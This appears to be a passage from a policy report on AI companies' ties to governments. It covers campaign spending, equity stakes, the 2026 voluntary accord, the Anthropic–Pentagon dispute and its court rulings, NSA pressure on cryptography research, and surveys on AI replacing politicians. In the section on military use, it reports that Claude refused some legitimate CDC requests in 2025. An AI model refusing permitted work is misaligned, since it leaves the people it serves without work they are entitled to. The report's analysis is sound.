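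Leading the Future's committees spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race, and she lost on November 3. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". White also found that the side backed by AI and crypto committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. One crypto campaign in Ohio accounted for more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides, so the total reflects crypto spending more than AI spending.

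The losses also do not prove that the advertisements had no effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes an election in which Democrats won control of Congress and opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Many Republicans would have lost close contests that year no matter who paid for their advertisements. AI money also succeeded in at least one competitive seat, where Public First spent $600,000 against the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans and a Democrat unseated him.

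Donors can stop giving more easily than an agency can leave a data platform. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The strongest reason for donors to keep giving is that the other network might keep spending after they stop. Legislators still risk facing several million dollars of hostile advertising, but the poor results of 2026 have probably made that threat less frightening.

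### People who move between companies and government

Governments hire from AI companies because few other people know how to build and test advanced models. The companies hire former officials for their contacts and their knowledge of how government makes decisions.

In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on technology. They did not have to give up their jobs, so a serving officer could also be an executive of a company that sells to the armed forces.

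The Army bars the four from projects that could profit them or their employers. This rule can stop officers from steering particular contracts, but it does less to stop them from learning broadly what the Army will want in five years, or from seeing military problems as problems that software can solve. Both can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and either could help the Army as well as the companies.

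Civilian officials have moved from industry to government in more familiar ways. Michael Kratsios, who became the White House's chief science adviser in 2025, had been a manager at the AI data company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders finance Leading the Future. David Sacks advised the president on AI and crypto while remaining a partner in his own investment firm, with waivers from conflict-of-interest rules.

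Former senior officials have also taken roles at AI companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after stepping down as head of the National Security Agency. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and the watchdog that vets such jobs told him not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office.

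Like Musk's government post, these careers show access but do not prove capture. Such proof is rare because officials seldom write down their motives. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If such moves were completely banned, it would have to rely more on what the companies chose to tell it.

Any one person can easily end the tie by resigning, but an agency that relies on outsiders for all of its technical judgement can't end it so quickly.

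### From Intel shares to OpenAI's offer

The US government owned parts of technology companies before it discussed owning parts of AI developers. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that the previous administration had awarded Intel but not yet paid, so the government was in effect getting shares in return for a subsidy it had already promised. The rest came from a programme for making secure chips.

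The two weeks before the agreement show how hard it can be to tell partnership from pressure. On August 7 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan went to the White House and kept his job, and on August 22 the two sides announced the deal. Intel got its money, and the president now had a reason to want the company to succeed. The government got shares but no board seat, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Ending the arrangement would be awkward for both sides, because Intel cannot dismiss a shareholder and the government could depress the share price by selling a large holding quickly.

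Intel makes chips, but the later proposals concerned companies that develop AI models. News reports often did not distinguish between proposals, talks and completed deals, so the table separates them.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Steel gives the government a "golden share", with a veto over certain business decisions | Done |
| August 2025 | The government agrees to take about 10% of Intel | Done |
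| May 2026 | The government takes stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, including IBM | Done |
| Shortly before June 5, 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders makes the case for public ownership of AI companies | Proposed |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump tells reporters that the government may take stakes in AI developers | Discussed |
| July 2, 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI has suggested giving the government 5% of itself | Discussed |

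Sanders wanted half of the companies' stock, whereas Trump named no share when he said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, links the remark to pressure from Trump's supporters, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon, who had been attacking AI companies for destroying jobs and concentrating power. The following day Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported that the administration and OpenAI were in discussions but had not settled the details.

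*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI first approached the White House about the idea more than a year earlier. A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The plan might need an act of Congress.

Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI (The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026)). OpenAI's offer could also be protective, since a company under government pressure might gladly give up 5% of its stock to avoid a law that took half. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) places the offer at a time when officials were scrutinising the likely misuse of advanced models and asking whether Americans would benefit from the industry's wealth.

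*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a version of Altman's suggestion in which each leading AI company, including OpenAI's competitors, would give the government a 5% stake. OpenAI would then not bear the cost alone, and the government would have a financial interest in the whole industry. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $48 billion at the time.

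The percentage of shares a government holds is a poor measure of its control over a company. An ordinary 5% holding seldom decides a shareholder vote, while US Steel's golden share lets the government veto the closure of production facilities. Deutscher found it unclear whether officials would seek similar powers over AI companies. Unlike a private investor, the government can also close a company's foreign markets, which gives it influence out of proportion to its shares. On July 1, the day before the report of OpenAI's offer, the Commerce Department lifted export controls that it had placed on Anthropic.

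The OpenAI proposal appears to have gone no further than talks. By early December 2026 no completed transfer of shares from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI to the US government had become public, and Sanders's proposal had not become law. Deutscher reported that such a transfer might need legislation, which since the midterms would require a Democratic Congress to agree to give a Republican administration a large holding. The reported talks also did not settle who would control the shares.

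### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

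The companies agreed to four voluntary steps, including keeping "robust internal controls", working with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls worked, and setting up a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making the steps law later. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

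Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means a company can leave without a legal penalty. He planned a committee of about ten people to monitor it and promised to name an overseer after consulting the industry. If the companies help choose the person who checks them, the arrangement starts to resemble capture. But an overseer appointed by the president, with no legal limits on the role, could also pressure companies that displease the president. Which danger is greater would depend on who is appointed and what powers they have, and the signing settled neither.

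The pact let the president answer public fears about AI shortly before an election without asking Congress for a law, and on the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The companies avoided binding rules for the moment and won his support for data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he backed rapid expansion despite local opposition, and said the executives had agreed in return to help communities by giving money to schools or reducing energy costs.

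Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump described the arrangement slightly differently, telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding strict rules, which could make them reluctant to report a failure that would embarrass the whole industry.

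Experts whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing after recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

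Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made similar voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023. The 2026 accord went further by calling for external auditors and board committees, which could at least leave a record for a future regulator to examine. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### China, the Gulf and Europe

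American officials bargain with AI companies from outside, but China's ruling party also works within them. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and many large private firms have a party committee among their staff. State bodies have also bought special shares of about 1% in subsidiaries of some internet companies. One such share, in a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, came with the right to appoint a director even though it was small.

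Chinese regulators also control the product. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Chinese AI companies are still more than departments of state, since they compete hard with one another, private investors own much of their stock, and local governments try to attract them. But unlike American companies, which can sue their government and win, they have no independent court in which they could realistically hope to defeat the party on a matter it considered vital.

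Gulf states often found or own AI companies themselves. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 with the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, as its chairman. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs the AI company G42. The same ruling families lead both the governments and the companies, so there is little point in asking whether the company has captured the government or the government has coerced the company.

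MGX, an investment company founded by Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and G42, has invested in OpenAI. A foreign government's investment vehicle held part of a leading American developer well before the US government discussed taking a share of its own.

European governments have less control over AI companies. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a minority investor in Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, alongside private shareholders such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. France wants a domestic supplier so that it depends less on American companies, and Mistral gains capital and a friendly government customer. Favouritism is a greater risk here than state control, because officials who have invested in a national champion may hesitate to buy a better foreign product or to let the champion fail.

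### Which way control runs

Companies can influence government through political money. This is well established in the United States, and Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry's methods with those of the oil, drug and crypto industries. The newer development is how quickly two camps within one young industry built networks to fight each other. When staff move between companies and government, companies mostly gain influence, though governments also gain the knowledge they need to supervise the companies. Former officials commonly sit on company boards, but it is much less common in peacetime for current executives to serve as uniformed advisers to an army that buys from their employers.

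A large buyer can set terms before signing a contract, but afterwards the advantage moves towards a supplier that controls the platform or has the only approved model. Most of these deals are ordinary procurement, and the Pentagon has depended on aircraft makers in a similar way for decades. Unlike aircraft, however, AI models can draft policy papers and recommend whom to investigate, so lock-in now extends to tools that influence officials' judgement.

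Shares and the White House accord give government the more visible role, as owner or overseer. Each also gives it a reason to be lenient with the companies. Shares could give it a profit motive, as Bloomberg worries, and a president who has vouched for self-policing will not want it to fail. State shareholdings are common in China, the Gulf and much of Europe. The United States has only recently begun taking stakes in healthy technology companies outside a financial crisis, and stakes in the leading AI developers would extend that practice.

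A few companies also have several of these ties at once. OpenAI has held a Pentagon contract, one of its executives became an Army Reserve officer, its president financed a super PAC and signed the White House accord, and the company offered the government part of its stock. If officials later had to decide whether to block the sale of one of its models, they would be ruling on a company that supplies and advises the government, whose president is a political donor, and in which the government might own shares.

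## What happens when a government and an AI company disagree

Anthropic had several of the same ties to the US government as OpenAI, including a Pentagon contract. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic's lawsuit made emails, memos and sworn statements public. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but her account relies mainly on facts that neither side contested.

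### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 national security users had their own version on looser terms than ordinary customers, and could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic prohibited two uses throughout: "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should. Only the contract enforced these prohibitions, because once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down.

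In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the surveillance that AI makes possible because he thought existing law was not written for it. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records or read public posts, and a model could assemble millions of them into files on individuals. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

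Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as too important to do without, which contradicted the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to use.

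Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The ban and the legal tools behind it

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and a much wider ban, which barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

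The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were among the agencies that stopped using Claude within days. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice of the label. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, had just written the four-page memo justifying it. That same morning he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government had a range of legal tools, some much harsher than others:

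| Tool | What it allows | In this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | An agency buys from someone else | The Pentagon could have done this at any time |
| Suspension or debarment | The government bars a company from contracts, normally after giving it notice and a chance to respond | The government did not use it |
| Section 3252, a 2011 law | The defence secretary keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems to prevent sabotage | Hegseth used it, and Lin struck down his decision |
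| Section 4713, a 2018 law | The head of an agency excludes a technology supplier that poses a supply chain risk | Hegseth used it, and an appeals court upheld his decision |
| Defense Production Act | The president makes companies put national defence orders first | Hegseth threatened to use it |

The table omits Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic because no law authorised it, as the government's lawyers later conceded. The state also has tools unrelated to buying, such as export controls, which it applied to Anthropic for a time.

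### Two courts, opposite answers

Anthropic sued on March 9. It brought two cases because, according to the law firm Jones Walker, it could challenge the first supply chain label and Trump's and Hegseth's orders in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco, but challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first label. On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the second label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Under the two rulings, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.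 Defence contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. Michael's memo was important evidence of the motive because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown.

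Lin also found that the label did not fit the law. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, which she read to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it instead, and Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered.

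The government's explanation changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic lacked the access to do this, the government argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many defence technology suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

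Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

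Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. But the two courts disagreed on whether the government had retaliated against a company for its views. They differed largely over how far to trust a defence secretary's judgement. Lin wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage, while the Washington majority gave more weight to the danger that a restricted model might fail at a bad moment.

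On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted then that the court would probably agree to it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Going into December 2026, Claude was still shut out of Pentagon systems, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's access to the rest of the government.

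### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the country uses lawful force. Voters chose the president, Congress can restrict weapons and surveillance, and courts can enforce those restrictions. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces.

There is also a practical argument that commanders can't easily make plans that depend on a tool if its maker decides what it is for. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A model can also refuse a legitimate task without anyone intending it to. In 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the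 ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the Pentagon used a different version, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

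The best reply is that Hegseth could have had everything this argument requires by changing supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier. Democratic control of the armed forces doesn't require control of every company that might sell to them. The government's answer was that Claude could still reach military systems through contractors' products after a change of supplier. But Lin noted that Michael's memo had not given this as a reason for the label, and that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to cover subcontractors. "Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, often in secret, and Congress has been slow to legislate on new uses of AI.

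Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customers where its model fails, and that some uses would endanger the rights of the citizens the military exists to protect. Companies commonly refuse to sell for certain purposes, and the government can normally buy from another company.

That freedom is harder to defend when only a few companies make the leading models. If all of them adopted the same two prohibitions, their terms of service would become national defence policy without a vote. Citizens who disagreed could not remove Amodei, and his successor could drop the limits or add new ones. The objection is weaker here because Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but it would be much stronger against a company whose model the military could not replace.

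The public leaned towards Anthropic. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought companies had a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently. A smaller majority, 53%, would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would instead require them to give the military full access.

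On the dispute itself, 47% of respondents called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. Respondents were judging a threat, since the survey took place the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before he and Trump acted on it. Most (56%) had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who knew of it, 50% called the penalties overreach and 35% called them necessary.

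Most Republicans (65%) and Democrats (73%) agreed that companies should set limits, but they disagreed about using emergency laws to force those companies to comply, which 54% of Republicans favoured and 57% of Democrats opposed. Only 14% of people trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI. The same share chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

### What rival companies did

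OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The deal supports Hegseth's claim that he had alternatives, and shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when its competitors want the work.

Parts of the industry sided with Anthropic, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting the company, as did four technology trade associations. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, later issued a statement of concern about the September ruling (Jones (2026), *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Some conservatives also objected. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*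 called the label "plain old bullying".

This open conflict is strong evidence that the US government and AI companies have not completely merged. A company that was part of the state could not have refused a demand from the defence secretary, sued him and won in one of two courts, as Anthropic did with public support from its competitors' employees.

The penalties also show how a state can pressure companies to comply without owning them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Google chose not to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers and did not declare Google a security risk. A company that refused in 2026 risked losing customers far beyond the Pentagon. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried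 about the penalties, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon contract.

Even a penalty that a court later strikes down can have this effect, because customers may leave before the ruling. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company that relied on defence work might have accepted Hegseth's terms without a public argument, and nobody outside would have known about the disagreement.

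The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic while punishing it, and the two continued to depend on each other throughout the lawsuit. In April, Anthropic discussed its powerful new model, Mythos, with White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was defending the label in court while working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

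### Quieter pressure over cryptography

A much less public dispute involved the NSA. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the agency had weeks earlier privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

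On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of the background in a joint statement. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They added that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

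The statement neither announced a pause nor mentioned a request for one. The companies defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Accounts of the government's role conflict. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. There is firm evidence that the companies and the government coordinated over what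 to tell the public, but the reports of a request to pause rely on unnamed sources.

Even if the NSA did make the request, it may not have coerced the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own good reasons to keep a method of attacking encryption secret, and the US government was the natural body to warn. But Anthropic would have received the request while it was fighting the NSA's parent department in court, and OpenAI had seen what happened to a supplier that refused. A request could therefore have put a good deal of pressure on both companies without any threat.

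VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was sensible. If his account is right, the government already has some power over which models reach the market, without published rules or reasons. Anthropic could challenge the supply chain label in court because Hegseth had issued it as a formal decision. But a company that agrees to a private request usually has no decision to appeal, and a competitor or citizen harmed by the agreement may never learn of it.

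## How many people want AI to replace politicians, and who they are

Support for letting AI take over from politicians varies widely between surveys. *European Tech Insights 2019*, a report from Spain's IE University, found that one in four Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country (Rubio and Lastra, 2019). Two years later the university found that 51% of Europeans would give some seats in parliament to an algorithm. But when three political scientists put a similar idea to a British sample in November 2024, nearly four in five people gave it the lowest possible score.

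Part of the gap comes from the choice of country, because Britons were also the Europeans most opposed to the idea in the 2021 survey, with 31% in favour. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest.

### What the questions offered

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". The political scientist Pascal König objected, in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2022), that this question combines two proposals, so people who wanted only a smaller parliament could not support one without also accepting the algorithm. He added that people may want fewer members of parliament because they are unhappy with politics.

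The question also described the algorithm as serving respondents' interests, which is what a sceptic would doubt. The published results show four answers, from "strongly in favor" to "strongly against", with no "I don't know", although several other questions in the survey had that option. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, and another 35% somewhat in favour.

Respondents were less willing to let an AI decide their own affairs. About a third of Europeans said they would rather have an AI than a human decide on their visa for working abroad, 30% said so for their welfare payments, and 25% for a mortgage. This reluctance suggests that much of the appeal of letting an algorithm vote on laws lay in getting rid of some politicians.

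Support varied widely between European countries, from 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy to 44% in the Netherlands and 31% in Britain. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against. NBC Washington gives the total sample as 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, so even a random sample would leave a margin of error of around six points on each national figure. Sampling error of that size cannot explain the differences between Spain, Britain and China. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of survey research, describes an earlier study of 142 countries that also found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI in decision-making. Sixty percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most people over 55 did not.

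Others repeated the 2019 result in stronger terms. Rubio and Lastra wrote of letting an AI make important decisions, but the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) said that a quarter of people would prefer AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians". Someone could want an AI to set interest rates or plan hospital places and still want an elected government for everything else.

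Europeans showed much less enthusiasm for AI in IE University's more recent *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), in which 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI one and 81% would not trust AI to manage their personal finances. These questions were not about politicians, so the answers cannot show that support for AI politicians has fallen. But they do suggest that the 51% support found earlier never reflected a general wish to take orders from machines.

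### Helping politicians or deciding for them

The British figure comes from *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025), which surveyed online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan about assistance and delegation separately. It asked people to think about how AI would advance over the next few years, and then to rate their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", each from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

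In Britain, support averaged 2.12 for assistance and 1.40 for delegation. In Japan, the averages were 2.48 and 2.21, a much smaller gap. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average person in both countries leaned against even assistance, and almost half of Britons did not support assistance at all.

Pickering and colleagues calculated the means after dropping anyone who skipped a question or answered "Don't know", which left 990 of 1,322 Britons and 2,117 of 2,611 Japanese. The word "robots" may have lowered support by making people picture a physical robot sitting in parliament, just as the phrase "maximise your interests" probably raised support in the IE survey.

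König's German survey, from August 2021, used a longer scale. He asked people to rate six uses of AI, each giving it more authority than the last:

1. Routine administrative tasks
2. Complex administrative tasks
3. Informing political decisions, for example in ministries
4. Assisting members of parliament with their decisions
5. Taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. Standing as a candidate in elections

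Average support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine administration scored above the midpoint. Across the last two uses, 10% of respondents averaged 3 or more out of 5. That 10% includes people who averaged exactly 3, the midpoint, and may have been indifferent. König had introduced the questions with real cases of AI assisting or replacing professionals outside politics, which might have made people more receptive.

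A mixed arrangement can be more popular than leaving decisions entirely to politicians or entirely to AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of a system that gave politicians 75% of the weight in a decision and AI 25%. In a closely divided parliament, a quarter of the votes would often settle the result, giving AI more influence than its 25% share suggests. Respondents may have assumed that politicians would stay in charge without considering this.

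People's general views of AI predict their answers better than their politics does, at least for AI assistance. In a British study by Pickering and colleagues, age, sex, education, trust, attitude to risk and left–right position explained 10% of the variation in support for AI assistance. Adding three questions about AI itself raised this to 27%. One asked whether AI has many beneficial applications, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answering 7 rather than 1 was associated with about 1.4 points more support for AI assistance, while being on the far right rather than the far left was associated with about 0.4 points more.

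König found the same in Germany. Optimism about AI was by far the strongest predictor of support for using it in administration and to assist politicians, but it predicted support for replacing them less than half as strongly. Good experiences with a shopping assistant or a translation app might therefore make people more willing to accept AI in administration without making them want it to replace politicians.

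British graduates were more open than non-graduates to AI that assists members of parliament, but more hostile to AI that decides for them. Women and older people were generally more sceptical in both countries, although in Britain the gender gap on delegation disappeared once the researchers accounted for attitudes to AI.

### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

The most quoted recent figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI. In its online Global Dialogues, people answer questions and vote on one another's statements. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* covers four rounds between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people.

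In one of these rounds, 58% of participants trusted their AI chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted their elected representatives to, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. Thirty-eight percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

The project has since described these results inconsistently. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) says that 58% trust chatbots *more than* their representatives, as if participants had compared the two directly. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who agree that AI could make better decisions. The earlier version is more plausible, because 36.6% agreed with that claim in a later round of the Dialogues. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, at least 30%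 trust the chatbot but not the representatives, but the two figures alone do not show that a majority trusts the chatbot more.

The participants are not typical of the world's population either. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they need a reliable internet connection. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35, and the sample was more urban and more comfortable with technology than the general public. The project says the Dialogues are not a nationally representative poll. Participants probably use chatbots more than most people do, so the 58% is likely too high for the public as a whole.

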